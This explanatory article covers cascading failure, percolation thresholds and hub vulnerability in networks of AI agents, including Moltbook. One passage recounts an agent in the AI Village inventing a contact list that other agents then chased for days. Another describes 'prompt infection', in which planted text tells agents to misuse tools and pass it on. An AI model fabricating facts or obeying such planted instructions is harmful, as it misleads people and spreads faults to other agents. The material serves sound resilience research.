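# Cascading failure, percolation and hub vulnerability in networks of AI agents

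## What can fail in a network of AI agents, and how does failure travel?

A network of AI agents is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that use one another's outputs. One agent may divide a job and hand out the parts while others search the web, write code or check results, often using the same files and software services. Such a network can take on tasks too large for a single agent, but a problem in one agent can spread to the others. In a cascading failure, or cascade, the failure of one or a few members causes others to fail in turn.

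Engineers dealt with cascading failures long before AI agents existed. When a line in an electricity grid fails, its load moves to nearby lines and may overload them too. The Italian blackout of 2003 also disrupted railways, health care and financial services. Network science, the study of how the pattern of connections in a system affects the behaviour of the whole, has mathematical tools for analysing such cascades. Applying them to AI agents requires defining the network's members and connections, and what it means for either to fail.

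### Agents, orchestrators and workers

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions, follow instructions and write code. By itself it only returns text. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools and observes the outcome, then starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back as input. The loop distinguishes an agent from a fixed pipeline, in which a programmer sets every step in advance.

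At each step, an agent's model works only from its context, which consists of the instructions, messages and tool results that the software gives it, up to a maximum size called the context window. A fault in one agent can therefore reach another agent's model only by changing what enters that model's context or keeping something out of it.

An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents, called workers, and collects their results. Some developers call it a supervisor or manager. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a real system of this type, the research feature of the Claude models. A lead agent reads the user's question, draws up a plan and creates subagents that search different aspects of the question in parallel. Each subagent receives an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task. The subagents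 report their findings to the lead agent, which decides whether more research is needed. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims to their sources. Simple fact-finding needs one agent, while complex research might use more than ten.

People use teams of agents because they can perform better than a single agent. On an internal Anthropic test, a team of one Claude Opus 4 and several Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. Multi-agent systems also required much more computation, using about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models process) as ordinary chats. Both figures come from Anthropic and concern models from the first half of 2025.

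Agents affect one another through several channels. They send messages, such as an orchestrator's description of a task or a worker's report. They call tools, such as a search engine or a database, often through a tool server, a program that offers such services to any agent that connects to it. They may also read or write a shared store, such as a memory, document collection, message board or cache. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, so two agents can be linked without exchanging messages, for example when one reads a file that the other wrote.

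Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding tools, which already start workers under an orchestrator to handle parts of a task in parallel. But agents serving different employees could also interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so a network can form without anyone designing it.

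### Nodes, links and hubs

Suppose an orchestrator must produce a report on ten national markets. It gives each of its ten workers one country, waits for all their findings and merges them. The workers exchange nothing with each other, as was also true of the subagents in Anthropic's system.

In network science, the eleven agents are nodes and the connections between them are links. The degree of a node is the number of links it has. This network has ten links. The orchestrator has degree 10 and every worker has degree 1, so the average degree is 20/11, or about 1.8. A hub is a node with far more links or traffic than most others, so the orchestrator is a hub. If all eleven agents drew their figures from one document store, its traffic could make it a hub too, although it is not an agent.

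Links between agents usually have a direction. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw a link from agent *j* to agent *i* when the output of *j* enters the context of *i*. They record the links in a matrix *A*, where *a<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the link from *j* to *i* exists and 0 otherwise. In the example, each of the ten workers has one link from the orchestrator, for its task, and one link back, for its report, which makes 20 directed links. An error by the worker on France can reach the worker on Japan only through the orchestrator, in two steps. An error by the orchestrator can reach all ten workers in one step.

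This way of drawing agents is close to how programmers build them. *Token Coherence* (2026) notes that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building such systems, represent agents as nodes in a graph and pass information through messages or shared memory. It reports that in every framework examined, when an agent changes a document, the orchestrator copies the whole new version into the next prompt of each agent that might need it. This spreads mistakes as well as corrections.

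### Four layouts

A network's topology is its pattern of links. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a star, such as the orchestrator with its ten workers, every other agent is linked only to the central one. A hierarchy puts supervisors between the orchestrator and the workers. With eleven agents, one orchestrator might direct two supervisors with four workers each. In a mesh, or flat layout, every agent is linked to every other and none is in charge.

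Counting links without regard to direction, the four layouts compare as follows for eleven agents.

| Layout | Links | Highest degree | Steps between the two most distant agents | Largest group still connected after the worst single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Star | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Hierarchical | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mesh | 55 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The chain, the star and the hierarchy all use ten links but break in different places. The star and the mesh have the same highest degree, but only the star has a hub, because every agent in the mesh has degree 10. The mesh is more resilient, but it needs more than five times as many links, each of which adds messages and computation.

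Published studies use different names for the same network layouts. Xie and colleagues use "centralised" for the star, "layered" for the chain and "decentralised" for the mesh, and add a layered variant in which agents on the same level also talk to each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares centralised and decentralised teams with independent agents that have no contact, and with a hybrid that combines an orchestrator with contact among peers. It reports coordination overhead of 285% for the centralised team and 515% for the hybrid, with no statistically significant difference in performance between them, so more links do not reliably improve performance.

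### Loss, overload and spread

Failure can travel through the same eleven agents in three quite different ways.

Loss occurs when a node stops and other nodes can no longer reach each other through it. If the worker on France crashes, the report lacks a chapter but the rest of the network stays connected. If the orchestrator crashes, the ten workers still run but can no longer reach each other. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records a simple case, reported by a user of the open-source agent-building tool Flowise, in which a chain stopped at its first agent and never ran the others. A slow node can have much the same effect as a stopped one. Anthropic's lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish, so one subagent that was still searching could hold up the entire system.

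*PANDA* (2026), which proposes a decentralised design for agent teams, reports the harshest test of agent loss. The experimenters set a crash probability of 0.5 at every step and made sure that at least one agent crashed in each task. None of the baseline systems, which included Magentic-One, AgentNet and IoA, completed any task. IoA also took longer to fail because it could detect a crash only when a subtask timed out. The crash rate is higher than any operator would tolerate, and the comparison comes from the designers of a competing system. The test is good evidence that the baselines could not recover from losing an agent, but little evidence of how often they would lose one in ordinary use.

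The mathematics of node loss describes whether the surviving nodes stay connected. Its central quantity is the percolation threshold, the fraction of nodes that must be lost before a large network breaks into small pieces.

Overload occurs when one node's work shifts to others that cannot handle it. Suppose that each worker in the example can handle 25% more than its usual share, and that the orchestrator divides a stopped worker's tasks equally among the rest. After one crash, the other nine workers each carry 11% more. After two, the remaining eight each carry 25% more, which is their limit. A third crash leaves seven workers with 43% more each, and all seven fail even though nothing was wrong with them. Modeling overload requires a load and a capacity for every node, and a rule for where the load goes next, none of which is part of a calculation of loss.

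A shared service often limits agents' capacity. In the study of open-source systems, developers reported contention for shared tools. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents with a fixed daily credit for a paid service. Each agent uses the service freely to advance its own task, and the credit runs out well before the reset. Every task then stalls, including those of agents that used very little.

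Unlike a power line, however, an agent past its limit does not necessarily stop working. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by the same institute, describes agents that lose earlier instructions or depart from their assigned roles as the context window fills. These agents keep producing output, but its quality is lower. Other agents may build on that output, and the overload then becomes a case of spread.

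Spread occurs when other agents adopt a false claim or a malicious instruction. The fault travels because all the agents keep running and all the links keep working. Xie and colleagues define adoption strictly enough to measure it. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer stand without the claim in its context. An agent that repeats the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

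A well-documented example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies have their own computers, a group chat and shared files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3 model, invented a list of 93 contacts. It told another agent to look the list up, and that agent created an empty file with a fitting name in the shared file system. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that then found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each spent more than eight hours on it before a human intervened. The agents ran on models from more than one company, so using different models did not prevent the spread. This single episode shows one route a false claim can take through a shared store, but not how often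 this happens.

Malicious instructions can take the same route. Text on a web page or in a message may contain instructions for the agent that reads it to misuse its tools and pass the text on. Lee and Tiwari named this method "prompt infection" in 2024. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, one risk assessment found 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. This count does not show how many agents complied.

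Faults spread through a network of agents much as an epidemic does, and the mathematics is similar. It compares the chance that a linked agent takes over a fault from another agent's output with the chance that an agent holding the fault drops it, and it also accounts for the pattern of links. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models error propagation from measurements of how single agents respond to faulty input, and finds that the model's predictions also depend on where the error starts and which agent's output counts as the result. For example, a false figure for France can stay in one worker's notes permanently and do no harm if the orchestrator leaves it out of the report.

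Distinguishing the three is useful because a change that helps with one can make another worse. If the ten workers could also talk to each other, losing the orchestrator would no longer isolate them. But the 45 extra links would also let a false claim spread between workers without passing through the orchestrator, where a check might have caught it.

An accidental fault, such as a crash or a misread chart, is equally likely to hit any node, so in the example it hits a worker ten times out of eleven. An attacker can choose the target and has good reason to choose the orchestrator.

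The assumption that accidents are equally likely to hit any agent is an idealisation, and perhaps an optimistic one. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced the causes of failure in systems for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. It attributes their fragility mainly to the collapse of the orchestrator, which has to keep a long plan consistent under uncertainty, rather than to a shortage of tools. If that is right, ordinary mistakes affect the orchestrator, which is the network's hub, more often than they would if they were spread evenly across agents.

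## Why can a network survive random losses but not the loss of its hubs?

Whether nodes are lost by chance or picked by an attacker matters more when a few nodes hold a large share of the links. Percolation theory, which physicists first used for problems such as the flow of liquid through porous rock, describes this exactly for very large networks. It treats each node as either working or lost. According to the review *The structure and function of complex networks*, the random failure of nodes is mathematically the same problem as site percolation.

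### The giant component

Suppose that nodes fail at random, one by one, in a network of a million nodes. The early failures remove little beyond the failed nodes and the occasional neighbour that had no other link. Later failures cut off whole clusters, and at some point the main body of the network breaks into fragments.

The main body of a network is its giant component, which Bollobás and Riordan define in *Robustness and Vulnerability of Scale-Free Random Graphs* as a connected component whose size grows in proportion to the number of nodes. For example, it might hold 30% of the nodes whether the network has ten thousand nodes or a billion. In a random network that has broken up, the largest piece grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so its share shrinks towards zero. The giant component disappears at the percolation threshold.

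### The Molloy-Reed condition

In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), Cohen, Erez and colleagues gave a short argument for when a giant component exists. They assumed random wiring, meaning that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their degrees. This is like giving each node as many loose ends as it has links, then tying the ends together in random pairs.

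Start in the main body and follow a link to the node at its other end. A node with ten links has ten times as many ends as a node with one, so it is ten times as likely to be there. Nodes reached in this way therefore have a higher average degree than nodes picked at random. If ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ the mean of the squared degrees, their average degree is

κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

One of these κ links is the one just followed, so κ − 1 lead onward. If κ − 1 is greater than 1, each step opens more links than it uses up, and the search keeps spreading. If it is less than 1, the search soon runs out of links. A giant component therefore exists when κ exceeds 2. Molloy and Reed had derived this condition by a different method in 1995, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledged, and it is now called the Molloy–Reed criterion.

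The argument leaves out loops, which are formed by links that lead back to a node the search has already visited. Cohen and colleagues justify this by showing that the fraction of links closing a loop is smaller than the largest piece's share of the network. That share is close to zero near the breaking point of a very large network, so loops can be ignored there.

### The threshold for random losses

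Now let each node fail with probability f. The node at the end of a link still works with probability 1 − f, so each link now leads on to (1 − f)(κ − 1) further links on average. The network reaches its threshold when this number equals 1, which gives

f<sub>c</sub> = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

where κ describes the network before any losses. Cohen and colleagues obtained the formula by working out the new degrees after the losses and putting them into the Molloy-Reed condition.

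Callaway, Newman and colleagues reached an equivalent formula in the same year in *Network robustness and fragility* and extended it to networks that lose links as well as nodes. The threshold depends only on the fraction of nodes that survive multiplied by the fraction of links that survive. A network that keeps 90% of its nodes and 80% of its links is therefore as close to breaking up as one that loses 28% of its nodes and no links.

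The simplest case is the Erdős–Rényi random network, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. Its degrees follow a Poisson distribution, so most are close to the mean and there are almost no hubs. For this distribution κ equals ⟨k⟩ + 1, so the threshold is 1 − 1/⟨k⟩. A network with a mean degree of 4 breaks up when 75% of its nodes have failed, and one with a mean degree of 1 is at the threshold before any node fails.

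### Why hubs raise the threshold

Hubs raise κ because κ depends on squared degrees. A node with 100 links adds 100 times as much to the mean degree as a node with one link, but 10,000 times as much to the mean squared degree.

The effect is strongest in scale-free networks, where the share of nodes with degree k falls as a power law, k<sup>−α</sup>. With an exponent α of 2.5, nodes of degree 10 are about 316 times as common as nodes of degree 100. A Poisson network with a mean degree of 4 almost never has a node of degree 100.

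Nodes of degree k contribute k² × k<sup>−α</sup>, or k<sup>2−α</sup>, to the mean squared degree. As larger degrees are included, the sum of these contributions grows without limit if α is 3 or less, while the corresponding sum for the mean degree stays finite if α is above 2. So when α is between 2 and 3, κ has no upper bound and the threshold approaches 100%.

In a finite network, κ is finite because the largest hub has a limited number of links, but that number grows with the network. For a smallest degree of 1, Cohen and colleagues estimate that the largest hub has about N<sup>1/(α−1)</sup> links, where N is the number of nodes. With a million nodes and an exponent of 2.5, roughly the value for the Internet at the time, that is about 10,000 links, which makes κ about 100 and the threshold about 99%. Above an exponent of 3, κ stays finite however large the network becomes. For an exponent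 of 3.5 and a smallest degree of 1, the formula gives a threshold of 50%, which matched the group's simulations.

Thresholds as high as 99% depend on very large hubs. When Callaway and colleagues made the power law tail off at degrees around 100, the threshold for an exponent of 2.5 fell to 83%. A giant component can also hold few of the surviving nodes. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues studied finite networks with a power law that starts at degree 1. In one that approximated the Internet, the random loss of half the nodes left only about 25% of the survivors in the giant component, and the component did not persist beyond a loss of 90%.

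### Removing the most connected nodes first

In 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási made the contrast between accident and attack widely known with simulations published in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They compared two networks, each with 10,000 nodes, 20,000 links and therefore a mean degree of 4. One was an Erdős-Rényi network. They grew the other by adding nodes one at a time and linking each preferentially to nodes that already had many links, which produces a power-law degree distribution with exponent 3. They then removed nodes either at random or in order of degree, starting with the most connected.

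They first measured the diameter, defined as the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% of the nodes left the diameter unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the Erdős-Rényi network, the diameter rose gradually, and the choice of nodes made little difference because they all had roughly the same number of links.

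They also tracked the size of the largest connected piece. Under random losses, the scale-free network shed single nodes and its largest piece shrank slowly, with no clear breaking point. Under attack, the network fell apart once about 18% of its nodes were gone. They put the breaking point for the Erdős-Rényi network at 28%.

A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes behaved much like the simulated scale-free network. Randomly removing 2.5% of its nodes, several times the usual router failure rate of about 0.33%, did not affect its diameter. Removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled the diameter. Under this kind of attack, the map broke up after losing about 3% of its nodes, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up at 6.7%. Albert and Barabási, in *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, report a similar contrast in food webs, where the nodes are species. The formula puts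 the threshold for random losses at about 95%, but the webs fell apart after losing roughly 20% of their species, starting with the best connected.

The average path is a poor measure once a network starts to break up, because nodes in separate pieces have no path between them. In *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, Crucitti, Latora and colleagues removed the most connected nodes from a scale-free network of 5,000 nodes and tracked the average path within the largest piece. It reached 30 steps when 10% of the nodes had gone, then dropped to 4 steps at 20%, even though the network was more damaged. They preferred to measure efficiency, the average of 1/d over all pairs of nodes, where d is the number of steps between the two nodes and a pair without a path counts as zero. Removing the most connected 2% of nodes halved the efficiency, from 0.24 to 0.12, and removing the top 10% brought it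 close to zero. The same 2% attack did less harm in scale-free networks where a node's neighbours also tend to be linked to one another, lowering the efficiency from 0.12 to 0.08.

Callaway and colleagues showed why attacks are so effective. They gave nodes of each degree their own chance of survival, so that an attack becomes the case in which every node above some degree is lost and every other node survives. The condition for a giant component is again that a link leads on to more than one further link, counting only surviving nodes:

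Σ k(k − 1) p<sub>k</sub> q<sub>k</sub> / ⟨k⟩ > 1

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of nodes with degree k and q<sub>k</sub> is their chance of survival. An attack removes the terms with the largest k, which make up most of the sum in a scale-free network. For a power law with exponent 2.7, an attack on just 1% of the nodes destroys the giant component.

For that exponent, however, the attacker has to remove every node with more than about 10 links. Broder and colleagues had described the web as robust because it stayed connected even without its well-linked pages. Callaway and colleagues point out that both descriptions fit the same data. Removing a small fraction of the nodes breaks the network, but that fraction includes nodes with so few links that they hardly look like hubs.

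The theory also casts doubt on the 28% that Albert and colleagues give as the Erdős-Rényi network's threshold for random losses. The formula for random losses gives 75%. For removal in order of initial degree, the condition above gives about 36%. Albert and colleagues recounted the degrees after every removal, which does more damage per node and so should lower the threshold. The 28% therefore looks like a threshold for attack rather than for random loss. It comes from the preprint, and *Nature* printed an *Erratum* (2001) to the published version.

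In *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), Cohen, Erez and colleagues gave a second analysis of attack, which split the damage into two parts. Removing the hubs lowers the largest degree in the network and deletes links from the remaining nodes as if at random. With an exponent of 2.5, removing the top 1% of nodes deletes about 22% of the remaining nodes' links. Cohen and colleagues then applied the formula for random losses to the remaining network and found a finite threshold for every exponent above 2, including those for which random losses never break an infinite network.

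The attack threshold depends strongly on the smallest degree, the fewest links any node has. If the smallest degree is 1, the threshold is at most a few percent. Every node in the network that Albert and colleagues grew had at least two links. For such a network, the equation of Cohen and colleagues gives a threshold of about 22%, not far from the 18% in the simulation. Communication also suffers before the threshold is reached. Near the threshold, the average distance within the largest piece grows with the square root of its size, whereas in an intact random network it grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

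### A million nodes, ten thousand hubs

As an example, a network might have a million randomly wired nodes, 990,000 with 2 links each and 10,000 hubs with 202 links each. The mean degree is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 202 = 4. The mean squared degree is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 40,804 = 412, so κ is 412/4 = 103. The threshold for random losses is 1 − 1/102, or about 99%. After that many losses, a surviving hub still has about two working links.

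Now suppose that only the hubs fail, 1% of the nodes. Ordinary nodes hold 1.98 of every 4 link ends, so a link from a surviving node leads to another survivor with probability 0.495. That survivor has one other link, so each link leads on to 0.495 further links on average. Because this is below 1, the network breaks up, leaving the 990,000 working nodes in short chains. A typical survivor is in a chain of about three nodes, and the longest chain has around twenty.

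A Poisson network with the same mean degree of 4 loses its giant component once 75% of its nodes fail at random. The equations of Callaway and colleagues also give the share of surviving nodes in the giant component at each stage of removal.

| Nodes lost | Survivors in the giant component, network with hubs | Survivors in the giant component, Poisson network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
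| 50% at random | 56% | 80% |
| 70% at random | 33% | 31% |
| 90% at random | 11% | 0% |
| The 1% with the most links | 0% | 98% |

The network with hubs can lose far more nodes at random before it breaks up, but it is not better connected at every stage. When half the nodes have failed, 80% of the survivors in the Poisson network are still connected to one another, compared with only 56% in the network with hubs, because most of its nodes have just two links and are easily cut off. A high threshold is therefore a weak guarantee for a system that needs most of its members to stay in contact.

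An attacker who knows nearly all the hubs can do almost as much damage as one who knows them all. Destroying the giant component completely requires removing about 99.5% of the hubs, but an attacker who removes all but 100 of the 10,000 hubs leaves a giant component of less than 2% of the nodes.

### An orchestrator with ten workers

A star of one orchestrator and ten workers is small enough to analyze by listing every case, without a theory of large networks. A single random failure has a one in eleven chance of hitting the orchestrator and isolating all ten workers. An attacker who knows the layout can target the orchestrator and isolate them every time.

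After one random failure in a team of eleven, the largest connected group averages 9.2 agents in the star, 8.8 in the hierarchy of the previous section and 7.7 in the chain. After the worst single loss, however, the star does worst of the three. Albert and colleagues found the same trade-off in large networks.

The one-in-eleven odds can also mislead an operator who runs many tasks. If every agent independently has a 5% chance of crashing during a task, at least one of the ten workers crashes in about 40% of tasks, and the orchestrator crashes in 5%. Adding workers makes a given random crash less likely to hit the orchestrator, but the orchestrator still crashes in 5% of tasks.

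The star has no threshold, because the orchestrator's chance of surviving random failures falls by the same amount with each agent lost. The threshold formula nevertheless gives one. The star's mean degree is 20/11 and its mean squared degree is 10, so κ is 5.5 and the threshold is 78%, or between eight and nine of the eleven agents. Yet after eight random failures, the orchestrator has only a 3 in 11 chance of still working.

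The discrepancy arises mainly because chance evens out when a network has many hubs. When 1% of the million nodes fail at random, about 100 of the 10,000 hubs fail, give or take ten, and the rest keep the network together. The star has only one hub, so a random failure takes either all of its hubs or none. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* says that removing a single node has only limited impact on a network's integrity, which is fair for large networks but wrong for the star if that node is the hub.

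The formula also assumes random wiring, but teams of agents are not wired at random. A link from a worker always leads to the orchestrator, which has nine other links, and a link from the orchestrator always leads to a worker, which has none. The formula replaces this alternation with an average of 4.5 onward links. In a mesh, ignoring loops causes the larger error. Eleven agents all linked to each other have a κ of 10, which would put the threshold at 89%, but the survivors stay connected no matter how many agents fail.

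The formulas also treat links as two-way, but one agent may read another's output without being read in return. Links on the web run one way too, and Albert and Barabási cite a survey in which only 28% of web pages lay in a core where every page could reach every other.

Some of these objections weaken as networks grow. Albert and colleagues' simulations gave nearly the same curves with 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 nodes as with 10,000, which suggests that about a thousand nodes are enough for random variation to average out. The direction of links and deliberate wiring matter at any size. For a population of thousands of agents, the thresholds could be a reasonable guide if the links are close to random and someone has measured how many each agent has.

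## Do real networks, including those of AI agents, have such hubs?

The difference between accidental failures and attacks matters in practice only if real networks have hubs. In 1999 Barabási and Albert argued that many do. As Holme recounts in *Rare and everywhere* (2019), they found power-law degree distributions in three different networks and proposed a single cause, preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

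### How a network could grow hubs

Suppose each new node brings m links and attaches them to existing nodes with a probability proportional to their degree. After t nodes have joined, the network has about mt links, and so 2mt link ends. A node of degree k holds k of those ends, so the next arrival gives it about m × k/(2mt), or k/(2t), new links. Solving this growth rule gives a node that joined at time s a degree of about

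k = m√(t/s)

In a network of 10,000 nodes with m = 2, the first node ends up with about 200 links, the hundredth with 20 and the five-thousandth with fewer than 3. Nodes with more than k links joined before time tm²/k², so they make up m²/k² of the network. The share with exactly k links therefore falls as k<sup>−3</sup>, the same exponent as in the network that Albert and colleagues attacked.

Under preferential attachment, the hubs are the oldest nodes. But other mechanisms also produce power laws, and some variants of preferential attachment do not, so the shape of a degree distribution is weak evidence of how a network grew.

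### Are scale-free networks rare?

Early studies often plotted degree distributions on logarithmic scales and looked for the straight line that a power law produces. Other distributions can look almost as straight. The main alternative is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. It can also produce large hubs.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, ran a stricter test on 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. They converted each data set into one or more simple, undirected, unweighted networks and dropped those too sparse or too dense to be scale-free. For each remaining network, they found the degree above which a power law fitted best and estimated its exponent. They checked whether the data could plausibly have come from that power law, rejecting it if the p-value was below 0.1, and compared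 its fit with that of four other distributions. The comparison slightly favoured the power law because it used the part of the data that suited the power law best.

They sorted the data sets by strength of evidence. The categories overlap, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

| Evidence | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | Meets neither of the next two requirements | 49% |
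| Super-weak | No alternative beats the power law in at least half of the simple networks | 46% |
| Weakest | The test cannot reject a power law in at least half | 29% |
| Weak | As above, and the power law covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | Weak and super-weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half | 10% |
| Strongest | Strong in at least 90%, and super-weak in at least 95% | 4% |

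The log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%. Even the exponential distribution, whose tail is too thin for very large hubs, fitted better than the power law more often than it fitted worse. No social network was in the strong category, but 28% of technological networks were. Fungal growth networks made up 28% of the collection, and none was scale-free. Leaving them out raises the super-weak share from 46% to 65% and the weakest share from 29% to 40%, but the strong share only from 10% to 13%.

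Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, objected to defining scale-free networks by a pure power law, because real networks are noisy and few will follow one. Even preferential attachment does not generate a pure power law. The paper's definition requires only that the distribution approach a power law at the largest degrees, and allows a slowly changing factor, such as a logarithm, to bend the curve elsewhere. The team applied three estimators of the exponent to 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes and classified 49% of the undirected networks as power-law. Among directed networks, 24% qualified on both incoming and outgoing links and 82% on at least one.

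The two studies' results differ partly because they accept different exponents. Voitalov and colleagues accepted exponents up to 5, a limit they call arbitrary, while Broido and Clauset's strong category stops at 3. This matters for robustness because the threshold for random losses approaches 100% in large networks only for exponents up to 3. A network with an exponent of 4 could pass the looser test and still break up after moderate random losses. Voitalov and colleagues also argue that no hypothesis test can settle whether a finite set of degrees comes from their broader class, so their 49% figure has no error rate.

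*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares each network with smaller random samples of its own nodes to check whether the degree distributions change with size as a scale-free network's should. Many of the networks passed this test. Holme thinks the dispute is partly about terminology.

Neither side's answer settles the question of robustness, because the threshold formula uses the mean degree and the mean squared degree, whatever distribution they come from. A log-normal network with a mean degree of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the natural logarithm of the degree has a κ of about 38 and therefore a threshold of about 97%. Broido and Clauset's results do undermine the extrapolation to ever larger networks. If most networks were scale-free, the mean squared degree divided by the square of the mean should grow steeply with size. They found no such general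 pattern, and some networks with a few hundred nodes had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. The degrees of a particular network are therefore a better guide to its threshold than its size or its supposed type.

### Fragility by design

A system may withstand common disturbances and break under rare ones for reasons other than hubs. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Carlson and Doyle proposed that engineering or natural selection tunes a system to perform well despite the hazards it normally meets, which leaves it very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected hazards.

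*Re-inventing Willis* describes a version of their example, a forest where lightning is more likely to strike some regions than others and the fire roads that stop fires cost money per mile. As a simplified case, suppose that a forest of 600 hectares has two equal halves, that 90% of strikes hit the northern half, and that the owner can afford to divide the forest into 40 plots. Each fire burns the whole plot where it starts and no others. With equal plots, every fire burns 15 hectares. To minimise the average loss, the owner should make 30 plots of 10 hectares in the north and 10 plots of 30 hectares in the south, which reduces the average to 12 hectares. But if the weather changes and 90% of strikes hit the south, the average fire burns 28 hectares, almost twice as much as with equal plots.

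This forest has no hub. Its weak points are the places the owner protected less because the risk there was low. Carlson and Doyle showed that such optimised systems can also produce a power law in the sizes of fires, so a power law does not show which of the two explanations is correct. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the biological parallel of an organism that copes with large changes in its environment but may die if a microscopic pathogen damages the mechanism that regulates its responses.

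Doyle and co-authors applied this idea to the Internet in a 2005 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that the routers with the most links sit at the edge of the network, where they collect traffic from many customers. Removing one cuts off the customers behind it but does not disconnect the core.

This appears to contradict the finding that the Internet map broke up after losing about 3% of its best-connected nodes. But the nodes on that map were domains, each a whole network under one administration, such as an Internet provider, rather than routers. Albert and Barabási report that randomly removing as many as 60% of the nodes on the same map did not affect the average path length. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* objects that it is unclear what disabling a domain would mean physically, and that the map leaves out how the system for routing traffic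 between domains detects and reacts to a break. The 3% figure is a sound result about the map, but it is weak evidence of how the Internet itself would fail.

The number of links alone, then, does not identify the critical node. Suppose two groups of ten agents work on separate halves of a project. Every agent is linked to all the others in its group, and a single relay agent connects the groups through two members of each. The relay has four links, while the other agents have nine or ten, but it is the only agent whose loss would split the network.

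Betweenness centrality detects this by measuring how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node. Of the 190 pairs among the other twenty agents, 100 consist of one agent from each group, and every path between them passes through the relay. Betweenness only approximates the traffic through an agent, because it assumes that messages take the shortest route and that all pairs communicate equally. Counting the messages that pass through each agent would be better.

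### The agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social platform for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is the largest agent network whose structure researchers have mapped in detail. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are supposed only to watch. Much of the activity is public, so several groups have reconstructed who interacts with whom.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, drew a link from each commenting agent to the agent it answered. Their network uses data up to 4 February and has 22,021 agents and 209,504 links. Counting links in both directions, the mean number per agent is 19, but the median is 5 and the maximum is 16,879. Highly connected agents mostly deal with agents that have few links, in a hub-and-spoke pattern. There is also a dense core of 140 agents, each with at least 49 links to others in the core.

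The published figures allow a rough estimate of the network's tolerance of random losses, if its links count as two-way. The account with 16,879 links alone contributes 16,879²/419,008, or about 680, to κ, which puts the threshold above 99.8%. It would be unsafe to rely on an estimate that depends on one account, because that account might fail at any time, like the orchestrator in a star. But even without it, the 3,612 links of *eudaemon_0*, the agent with the highest influence score, would keep κ above 33 and the threshold near 97%.

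The formula also assumes few loops, but agents on Moltbook cluster strongly. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) still found that the giant component held almost the same share of agents as in randomised networks with the same degrees. Degrees therefore seem to explain most of the network's overall connectivity.

Other measurements show strong concentration. The same study reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. In *Form Without Function* (2026), the median agent had made 4 posts or comments, while the two busiest had made more than 940,000 each. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.863 for Moltbook and 0.78 after the removal of suspected bots, compared with 0.37 in SocioPatterns, a collection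 of data on face-to-face contact between people. The coefficient is 0 when all nodes have the same degree and approaches 1 when one node has nearly all the links. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that activity on Moltbook is also more concentrated in a few communities than on Reddit. Li and colleagues found 70% of the posts they analysed in a single community called "general".

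It is less clear whether these degrees follow a power law. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found heavy tails but chose not to rely on fitted exponents. The distribution of comments per account changes slope at around 580 comments, perhaps because their data included at most 100 comments per post. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) builds on an earlier result that part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free. A partial sample could therefore fail a strict test even if the whole network would pass.

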